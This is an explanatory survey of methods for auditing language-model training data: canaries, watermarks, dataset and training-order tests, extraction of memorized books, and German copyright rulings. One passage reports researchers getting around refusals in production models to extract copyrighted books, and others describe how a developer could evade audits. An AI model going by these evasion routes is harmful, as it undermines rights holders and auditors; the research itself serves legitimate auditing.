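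One watermark adds the same random characters to the end of every document. The other replaces some letters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". Readers can't see the difference, but the tokenizer splits the altered words into unusual pieces.

In small models trained on 100 million tokens, random characters became easier to detect as the owner marked more documents, though marking more than about 200 helped little. Longer strings also helped, because averaging over more characters makes the losses on other seeds vary less. Lookalike letters worked less well when several owners used them, since the model then adapted to odd spellings in general.

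To check a much larger model, Wei and colleagues tested hashes that already appeared in the training data of BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but were hard to detect, because nearly all of those occurrences were in a single document.

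A developer can remove these marks by cleaning the text. *LexiMark* (2025) describes both random strings and lookalike letters as easy to detect and remove. Changes to the wording itself are harder to undo.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model rephrase each document several times, using a different secret key for each version to determine which words the model slightly favours. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private, and later uses a paired t-test to check whether the audited model predicts the published versions better than the private ones. All the versions come from the same rephrasing model, which avoids a flaw in earlier methods. Those methods compared human text with machine paraphrases, which a simple classifier could tell apart on four of five benchmarks.

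In one experiment, a Pythia model with a billion weights was trained further on 6.7 billion tokens, which included one copy of each of four rephrased benchmarks. No benchmark made up more than 0.001% of the text. The test based on rephrasing gave p-values that were all below 0.001, while dataset inference with unseen questions from the same benchmarks gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.71.

This guarantee is looser than the one for canaries. Rastogi and colleagues chose one version of each whole benchmark at random, so strictly speaking they made a single draw from a few alternatives. The tiny p-values come from treating every document as separate evidence, which would be fully justified if the published version had been drawn separately for each document. Their twelve checks on text the models had not seen gave p-values from 0.07 to 0.73, so treating documents this way seems to do little harm.

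*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar watermark but needs no private versions. At each position, a program combines the secret key with the two preceding tokens to split the vocabulary randomly into a green half and a red half. The rephrasing model is more likely to choose green tokens. To test a model, the auditor feeds it the published questions, records its top prediction for each next token, and counts how many are green.

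A model that never trained on the questions should predict green tokens half the time, however good it is at guessing words. Its predictions depend only on the preceding text, and the key makes a new split of the vocabulary for each new pair of preceding tokens. The auditor scores repeated cases only once. In one test, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. Without training on the questions, the expected number is 23,500 with a standard deviation of 108, so the model exceeded it by about 1,400, or 13 standard deviations.

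They trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, adding the rephrased benchmarks a varying number of times. The results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were:

| Times in the training data | p-value | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 9.5 points |
| 16 | below $10^{-12}$ | 18.2 points |

The test is therefore most sensitive when training on the benchmark has inflated the model's score the most. It works less well on short benchmarks, and Sander and colleagues concede that a developer could weaken the watermark by rephrasing the questions again. The test builds on *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which showed that fine-tuning on watermarked text leaves detectable traces.

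### The published order of a dataset

The order of a dataset can also act as a canary. If its creator shuffled 1,000 questions before publishing them, every possible order was equally likely. A model that was often trained on question 17 straight after question 16 will assign question 17 a higher probability in that position. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the log-likelihood of the published order with that of fresh shuffles.

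The simplest version ranks the published order among $m$ shuffles, so its p-value can't fall below $1/(m+1)$. To get smaller p-values, they cut the file into $r$ consecutive blocks and shuffle only within each block. For block $i$ they compute

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

and use a t-test to check whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. With 50 blocks, a file of 1,000 questions gives 50 separate comparisons of 20 questions each.

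The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text containing various benchmarks. In the main experiment, the test missed all three benchmarks that appeared only once in the text. It began to detect some at two to four copies, and at ten copies the p-values were $2\times10^{-11}$ or less. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the test works only if the model processes long stretches of the file at once during training. A developer who shuffles the individual questions removes the signal.

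The false-positive guarantee holds only if the creator shuffled the file. Many files have numbered entries, or similar questions next to each other, and any competent model will find that order easier to predict. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 parts of the MMLU benchmark because their test flagged them on models that could not have trained on MMLU. They urge dataset creators to shuffle their data and say publicly that they did.

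Across 38 comparisons of public models and benchmarks, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. With that many comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by luck about 4% of the time, so this result is weak evidence.

### The data order of a training run

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order of the examples is already random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the old text are still visible. Similarly, later training examples partly overwrite earlier ones, so a model memorizes the later ones slightly better and its likelihoods correlate weakly with the order.

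They imagine that Alice trained a model and suspects Bob of using it. Alice has her training transcript, which here is a list of texts $x_i$ and the positions $t_i$ at which her model trained on them. The null hypothesis is that Bob's model is statistically independent of Alice's training run.

The test assumes that Alice shuffled her data, so that every assignment of texts to positions was equally likely. If she trained in several phases, she only needs to have shuffled within the phase being tested. She can also use a random sample of the transcript, because the sample is still in random order.

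Under these assumptions, the argument is the same as for a canary. Alice can randomly reassign the positions $m$ times and compute the same statistic each time. If Bob's model is independent of her run, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ values. This holds for any texts and any training data, even if Bob trained on all of Alice's data in a different order.

Their statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between a text's likelihood under Bob's model and its position in Alice's run. Both lists are first converted to ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$, and there are no ties,

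$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose Alice trained on five texts in the order 1 to 5, and their likelihoods under Bob's model rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where 1 is the lowest. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.8. But 8 of the 120 possible orders give a $\rho$ at least that high, so the p-value is 0.067.

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but Alice has millions of texts. If the null hypothesis is true, the quantity

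$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}} \approx \rho\sqrt{n}$$

closely follows a standard bell curve when $n$ is large. A correlation of 0.01 gives a $t$ of 1 with 10,000 texts, which means nothing, and a $t$ of 10 with a million, which has a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. The number of texts needed for a p-value of $10^{-8}$ is roughly:

| Correlation | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 315,000 |
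| 0.001 | 31 million |

Using so many texts would be risky in dataset inference, where a larger sample magnifies any mismatch. In the data-order test, the shuffle prevents any systematic difference between early and late texts, so adding more texts never raises the false-positive rate. The test also takes little compute. Scoring a million 64-token texts on a model with 6.9 billion weights took about 75 minutes on one A100 chip.

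### What the reference model does

To allow for how predictable each text is anyway, Kuditipudi and colleagues subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model $\mu_0$, as in the reference ratio:

$$\phi = \rho\Big(\log\frac{\mu_{\text{Bob}}(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\Big)$$

The reference model must be independent of Alice's data order, but it may have trained on the same texts. A poor reference weakens the test but doesn't make false positives more likely. The table shows p-values for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, tested against its own data order with 20 million tokens.

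| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.008 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.001 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | $8\times10^{-12}$ |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | $8\times10^{-20}$ |

The best reference model has the same size and design as the tested model and was trained on nearly the same data in a different order. It predicts almost every text about as well as the tested model does, so subtracting its scores from the tested model's leaves mostly the effect of the order. An outside auditor will seldom have such a reference and will need more texts without it.

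If Bob's interface returns only text, Alice can give his model the opening of each training example and check how often the next token matches. On OLMo-7B, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 with one reply for each of 3 million openings. The test is much harder if she can't query his model and has only text it wrote. Comparing that text with successive batches of Alice's data took millions of tokens to give consistently low p-values.

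### Descent from one run

A low p-value is evidence that Bob's model descends from Alice's run, which is a narrower claim than saying Bob used the same data. The 12-billion-weight Pythia model gave a p-value of about $10^{-184}$ against its own data order. It gave 0.95 against the order of its counterpart trained on a deduplicated version of the same corpus. A Pythia model trained on the deduplicated corpus with a different random seed gave 0.54 against the order of the original run.

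Comparing outputs directly can't make this distinction. The researchers tried an earlier method that measures how often two models predict the same token. Two Pythia models from separate runs matched 80% of the time, while one of them matched a fine-tuned version of itself only 77% of the time. An investigator using this method would have wrongly concluded that the separate runs were related.

A high p-value therefore doesn't show whether Bob trained on Alice's corpus, because he could have used all of its documents in another order. A low p-value doesn't quite prove that he copied her weights, because someone who knows the order can train a new model in the same order. Banaei and colleagues did this when they reran a stage of OLMo 2's training.

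The test uses only a model's outputs, so it works even when the weights have been disguised. It can trace what a model learned to one training run, but it doesn't identify the exact weights that the run produced. The test also works on many fine-tuned models, and it showed that one public Pythia model is mislabeled.

### What an agreement would have to require

Each of these tests depends on a random choice that someone makes before training, and an agreement would have to specify who makes that choice and who may know about it.

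| Test | Before training | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | The data owner draws a string, adds it to the text and files a record of the draw | The string and its location, from the developer |
| Watermark | The data owner draws a key or seed and publishes only the marked text | The key or seed and any unpublished versions, from the developer |
| Published order | The dataset's creator shuffles it and announces this | Nothing |
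| Data order | The developer shuffles the training data and commits to the order | Nothing, though the developer may want to protect the data |

The owner can record a canary by filing a cryptographic hash of it with a third party. This prevents the owner from choosing a convenient string after seeing the finished model, and the hash reveals nothing about the canary if the string is long enough. A nine-digit number is too short because anyone could hash all billion possibilities, so the owner should add random characters to it before hashing.

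The developer should not know which records are canaries. If it denies using a collection, it could delete the canaries it knows about, and the test would miss real use. If it claims to have used a collection, perhaps because a regulator requires certain safety data, it could train on the canaries alone, so the regulator should hide them throughout the collection. Testing a canary through the developer's own interface also reveals it, so the auditor should use new canaries for the next test or run the model on a private machine.

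The data-order test needs protection from a dishonest developer. Alice has no reason to deceive herself, but a developer that wants to pass off a model as the product of a declared run could score the declared texts, sort them by likelihood and present the result as the training order, which would give a perfect correlation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) raises a similar worry about whole transcripts.

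Choi and colleagues propose a way to rule this out. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random 32-bit number, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public program turns the seed into the data order and the starting weights. An auditor who has only the hashes can recompute both. Changing a single character in one document gives an unrelated order, so the developer can't choose the order freely.

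The developer could still try all 4.3 billion values of the random seed on a finished model and report the best result. To allow for this, the auditor can multiply the p-value by 4.3 billion, which turns $10^{-20}$ into a still convincing $4\times10^{-11}$. But the developer could get more tries, which this correction doesn't cover, by making trivial edits to the documents. Requiring the developer to file the seed before training is safer, because there is no finished model to fit it to.

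The same scheme can reserve the last documents in the shuffled order as a held-out set, which gives dataset inference the random comparison texts it usually lacks. The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance.

The data-order test doesn't require a developer to reveal its whole corpus. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the transcript, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The auditor should choose which part, since a developer could pick texts whose likelihoods happen to fit the claimed order.

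An auditor can no longer add canaries or watermarks to the training data of an existing model, but can still look for hashes in the suspect data or test a benchmark that its creator shuffled. The auditor can use the data-order test only if the developer kept a record of the order.

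## Extracting memorized text

An auditor can try extraction on any finished model, because it requires no string planted in the data and no record of the training run. The auditor gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the real text. A reproduced page of a novel is also much easier to explain to a judge than a loss difference of 0.02 nats per token.

### Greedy extraction and repeated sampling

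The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens and uses the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target. In greedy extraction, the model outputs its most probable token at every step, so repeating the attempt gives the same result. The attempt succeeds if the output matches the whole target. In extraction by repeated sampling, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the auditor can measure how often the target appears.

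An auditor with token probabilities can calculate this without drawing any samples. For an opening of $a$ tokens and a target of $m$ tokens, the probability of the target is

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+m} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = e^{mL}$$

where $L$ is the target's log-likelihood per token, given the opening. The chance that the target appears at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

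Suppose the model gives 45 of the 50 target tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other five a probability of 0.6. Then

$$p = 0.99^{45} \times 0.6^5 \approx 0.636 \times 0.078 \approx 0.049$$

Random sampling produces the target about once in 20 attempts, so 60 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Greedy extraction succeeds the first time, because a token with a probability of 0.6 is always the most probable one. If one of the five tokens with that probability had only 0.45 and a rival token had 0.5, greedy extraction would fail every time. Yet $p$, the chance of producing the target in one sampled attempt, would fall only from about 0.05 to 0.037. A yes-or-no test based on greedy extraction can therefore miss a passage that the model has almost completely memorized.

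Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%. This is stricter than it may seem, since over 50 tokens it requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token. They sample from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting that slightly raises those tokens' probabilities and makes $p$ zero if any token in the passage falls outside the 40.

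Exact matching also counts a copy with one changed comma as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) accounts for near-copies by calculating a lower bound on the total probability of all continuations close to the target. It does this with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step.

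### How likely is the passage without training on it?

A reference model was essential for scoring single documents because training on a document once changes its score so little. When a model reproduces a long memorized passage, the auditor can rule out coincidence without an exact reference. Suppose a model that never saw a 50-token passage assigns it an average log-probability of −2.5 nats per token. Its probability $p$ of producing the passage is then $e^{-125}$, or about $10^{-54}$. If the audited model produces the passage once in 20 attempts, its rate is more than 50 orders of magnitude higher. A much better model that never saw the passage might average −2 nats per token, but this raises $p$ only to about $10^{-43}$.

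This argument fails for short or predictable passages. Any good model can continue a list of consecutive numbers, for example, without having trained on that list. The auditor can measure how often a model completes passages it hasn't trained on by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a formal test, using the same p-value that Niu and colleagues calculate from calibration documents. They tried it on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Each prompt had 50 tokens. The table shows how often greedy extraction succeeded on the training passages, and the false-positive rate estimated from the unseen passages.

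| Length of target | Success on training passages | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token targets, about a quarter of the apparent extractions would probably have happened without memorization. With 50-token targets, the model completed only one unseen passage, which reused text from the training data.

The target's length also changes how high $p$ has to be. To keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, $p$ must be above 0.95 for a 10-token target, but only about 0.000009 for a 50-token target.

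The two sets of passages differ in date, the same flaw that inflated scores on early membership benchmarks. If the newer articles are harder to predict just because they are newer, the threshold is too low. This could matter a good deal for 10-token targets, but it matters much less for a long passage whose probability is thousands of times the threshold.

The prompt also must not supply the text that the model is supposed to recall. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a text, it reproduced 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones, so success did not show that a passage was in the training data. The problem is less obvious when an automated search looks for prompts that make a model output a chosen sentence. Using such a search, they got Llama 2 13B to assign a high probability to a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson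 made in 2026, years after the model's training, but the prompt it found contained several words of the remark. An auditor who uses this method needs to run it on unseen sentences too.

### Repeated texts and larger models

Models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data. Banaei and colleagues measured the gains from exposure to arXiv papers in OLMo 2 1B. If the gain is spread evenly over the paper, one exposure multiplies the probability of a 50-token passage by about 3, and 32 exposures multiply it by about $6\times10^{15}$. Those 32 exposures would raise the probability of an ordinary passage from $10^{-54}$ to only roughly $10^{-38}$, so a model of that size would need many more copies before anyone could extract the passage.

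The texts with that many copies are often dull. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the training documents a partly trained OLMo 2 1B could continue word for word were software licences and other boilerplate. Famous quotations and popular books are more interesting.

Larger models memorize more of the same data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The smallest model, with about 350 million weights, completed 76,648 documents, and the largest, with 2.8 billion, completed 175,813.

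### How much a model can store

There is also a limit to how much any model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of $p$, a compression program that uses the model needs only $-\log_2 p$ bits to store it. The saving is the amount the model has memorized:

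$$\text{bits memorized} = 704 - (-\log_2 p)$$

As the researchers added more sequences, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers trained on random labels. Capacity depends on the material and the training, so 3.6 bits is a generous assumption for ordinary text.

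Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. A 50-token passage contains about 180 bits if a model that wasn't trained on it gives it an average log-probability of −2.5 nats per token. The 8-billion-weight model could therefore store at most 160 million such passages, or about 0.05% of its training data, even if it stored nothing else.

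The same arithmetic shows how a model can memorize an entire novel. At 3.6 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 360,000 bits. A model with 70 billion weights could store 252 billion bits, so the novel needs only about 1.4 millionths of its capacity. But the model can't memorize every document in the corpus this completely.

On real text with all duplicates removed, Morris and colleagues found that the extraction rate for training passages fell as the dataset grew, until it roughly matched the rate for unseen passages. They conclude that all successful extractions on their largest datasets came from general prediction skill. For some of their models, a simple loss test for membership reached an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate) even though no passage could be extracted. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that it was absent from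 the training data.

### Whole books from open-weight models

The largest study of book memorization found that it is uneven. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second half of each window (the target) given the first half. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one target whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table compares the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with that of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* for three models trained on Books3.

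| Model | Book | Coverage at $p \ge 1\%$ | Coverage at $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books had results like those for *Sandman Slim*. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%, even though it memorized a few books almost completely. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% for two models of similar size from other developers.

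Coverage measures short pieces, each prompted with real text from the book. Llama 3.1 70B also generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* in one run, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". The run used beam search and fed the model its own output as the next prompt, adding only chapter headings. The result had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Books published after the Llama models were trained served as a check for false positives. In one 2025 novel, no target had a probability above $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold was a trillion times higher, so it almost certainly missed some memorized text.

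Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore looked for a lower threshold. They paired each of four Books3 titles with a newer book by the same author and removed old text that the newer books quoted, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* prequel. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only one passage of *Killer Instinct*.

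A threshold set at the maximum from one comparison book has no known false-positive rate, because another unseen book might contain a more predictable passage. But the findings don't depend much on the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times stricter, coverage of the first three books is still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

An auditor who sees only the model's text output would miss most of this evidence. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to produce. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the auditor could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with 68.5% using token probabilities.

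### Books from production models

Commercial models usually return only text, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025 by giving them the first words of a book and repeatedly asking for more. It counted only long, nearly exact stretches of the original. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

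A plain request worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around refusals in the other two models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards more than how much it memorized. The settings also differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

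A more recent study shows why extraction tests still need unseen text for comparison. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled copyrighted books after fine-tuning on a writing task. Its main measure counts matching runs as short as five words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the researchers never ran this measure on books absent from the models' original training data, so nobody knows how many of the matches are false positives. The objection seems right, given how often OLMo 2 completed unseen passages of 10 tokens.

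### Memorization in court

The leading European case is GEMA v OpenAI, which the Munich Regional Court decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued over the lyrics of nine songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple queries.

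*Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that it was undisputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so extraction was not needed to prove it. The outputs mattered because they helped to show that the model itself contained a copy. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users were both acts of reproduction. The copyright exception for text and data mining covered preparing training data but not training the model. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an online case summary, lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court.

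The same court ruled against the AI music company Suno on 31 July 2026, as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports. It again found that the model contained copies, because people could extract the original songs from it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. It also says the ruling contradicts a British one in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

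Ahmed and colleagues note that the courts in the first two American judgments on training language models both remarked on the plaintiffs' failure to show that the models could output substantial copies of their books. One of those cases was *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, and others. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes that novel, yet hardly any of it can be extracted from them. Someone who relied on extraction alone would have wrongly concluded that Meta had not used the book.

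### Completing text that was absent as an exact string

A developer can also argue that its model completed a passage that wasn't in the training data. Liu and colleagues took the 50-token sequences that their models had completed, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

The researchers then searched the data for text resembling a random sample of these sequences. Every time, they found near-copies that had escaped deletion because they differed slightly from the originals. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share of sequences that the models still completed fell to about 1%. Much of what remained was easy to predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing an unpredictable passage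 from general knowledge. Their targets were only 25 tokens long, so the results probably overstate the problem for the standard 50-token test.

They also produced the effect deliberately. They chose recent texts, including part of a newspaper article, that models with up to 9 billion weights were very unlikely to have been trained on. For each text they made up to 2,000 garbled versions, for example by replacing many tokens with random ones or changing the case of letters. After fine-tuning on the garbled versions, many of the models could reproduce the original, even though those versions contained no long run of its tokens. A developer could train on a forbidden text this way, search its corpus for the exact wording, and truthfully report no match.

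Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training text should count as a member, so completing it is ordinary memorization. The two groups disagree mainly about the meaning of "member". Neither result is evidence that a model can recite a long, unpredictable passage without having learned it from its training data in some form. The definition still matters for an audit, because a declaration lists documents or datasets, and the model may have learned the passage from a different document.

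Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, though the model's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They extracted text from four places in the book, all of it widely copied quotation, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. An auditor who looked only at those places might have wrongly accused the developer of using the book.

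The auditor should choose passages that hardly anyone quotes, and search the web and the declared corpus for near-copies as well as exact ones. If the model reproduces a long passage that passes these checks, that is strong evidence that the wording was in the training data, whole or in overlapping pieces. If the model can recite most of a book, scattered quotations can't plausibly explain it, and the developer almost certainly trained on the full text. But the words are the same in every copy, so extraction can't show whether the developer used a licensed e-book or a pirated one.

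## What remains after further training

After training a model on the texts an auditor wants to test, developers usually train it further before release. This changes the model's outputs, and only experiments can show how much of the signal survives. The amount depends on whether the developer continued pretraining, fine-tuned the model for a particular task, or put it through full post-training, which turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

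### More pretraining

Banaei and colleagues measured forgetting directly in the OLMo 2 experiment. They compared the model that trained on the added documents with its twin at checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, an update being one training step on about 2.1 million tokens. Just before a document's copy arrived, the average effect was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. It jumped at the first checkpoint after the copy and then faded:

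| Updates since the copy | Tokens since the copy | Share of the peak effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 8–13 billion | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 25–34 billion | 19% |

Both models trained on the same data after the copy, so later training was overwriting the trace, rather than the twin catching up. The true shares are lower than these because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the copy, and some of the effect had already gone by then.

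An auditor who looked only at the final model would miss all of this. In that model, a document added early in mid-training has about the same effect as one added late, which suggests that the model forgets nothing. The falling learning rate creates this illusion. One training step raises a document's score roughly in proportion to the learning rate, which fell steadily to zero during mid-training, so documents added later started with a smaller effect. They also had less time to fade, and the steps that followed them were smaller and overwrote less. The two tendencies nearly cancel:

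| Position of the copy | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

With a constant learning rate, early and late documents would presumably start with similar effects, and the early ones would end up much fainter.

The learning rate was about ten times higher in the first of these periods than in the second, but the peak was only four times higher. One likely reason is that the early copies lost more of their effect before the first checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues also point out that a copy's position determines what other data surrounded it, and they could not separate the effect of that data from the effect of the learning rate.

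These curves cover at most 50 billion tokens, too few to extrapolate safely to the 4 trillion in OLMo 2's main pretraining stage, which the researchers could not afford to rerun. The trace fades more slowly over time, but the learning rate was also falling, so it is unclear how much the trace would have faded if the learning rate had stayed constant.

Traces of much older training do survive, although finding them takes far more text. The data-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can pick them up, because it needs only a slight average tendency for texts used later in a training run to score higher. They tested two OLMo models against the order of their first pass over the data, long after that pass had ended:

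| Model | Further pretraining | Text scored | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | below $10^{-10}$ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2,300 billion tokens | 256 million tokens | below $10^{-4}$ |

If each scored text had 64 tokens, as in the other tests, these p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.006 and 0.002. The test on the second model used four times as much text and still gave weaker evidence.

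Larger models keep more of this trace. The researchers tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights after 140,000 training steps, looking for the order of the texts from the first 70,000. With only 40,000 texts, the p-value was $2\times10^{-66}$. Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights or fewer gave much weaker results. The order can also survive later passes over the same data. The researchers trained a tiny model on the same children's stories ten times, reshuffling them for each pass, and could generally detect the order of the latest four or five passes.

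### Ordinary fine-tuning

An early demonstration that pretraining data can show through fine-tuning came mainly from image classifiers. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, considered an attacker who can query a fine-tuned model but not the pretrained model behind it. The difficulty is that fine-tuning may replace the labels. A classifier retrained to name pet breeds no longer gives a probability for "truck", so the attacker can't check how confidently it recognizes a truck from its pretraining data. Their attack uses the probabilities of all the new labels instead:

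1. The attacker pretrains many models, each on a random half of a dataset like the original.
2. The attacker fine-tunes each of them on data like that of the new task.
3. For a given image, the attacker records the probabilities that every model assigns to the new labels.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to recognize which probabilities came from models pretrained on that image, and applies it to the model under test.

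The attack grew weaker as fine-tuning changed more of the network. The researchers pretrained models on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images, and fine-tuned them on a similar set. The AUC was 0.684 when they retrained only the last layer and 0.624 when they retrained 90% of the weights, compared with 0.832 for an attack on the pretrained model itself. When they retrained every layer to recognize pet breeds, the AUC fell to 0.552. Fine-tuning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one fine-tuning example but does not protect the pretraining data, reduced the attack's success only slightly.

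Abascal and colleagues also fine-tuned Transformer-XL, an older language model with 283 million weights, to sort texts by topic. The attack identified the model's pretraining texts from Wikipedia with an AUC of 0.67 after fine-tuning on DBpedia, whose text resembles Wikipedia's, and 0.59 after fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers. These figures probably overstate the attack's strength, because all the comparison models came from the same published Transformer-XL, whose training texts the researchers already knew.

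Most fine-tuned language models still predict the next token, so an auditor can score pretraining texts on them directly. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their data-order test to 41 public models with 1 to 12 billion weights, 29 derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Other developers had made many of them, using a wide range of methods. The p-value was $10^{-8}$ or less for 34 of the 41.

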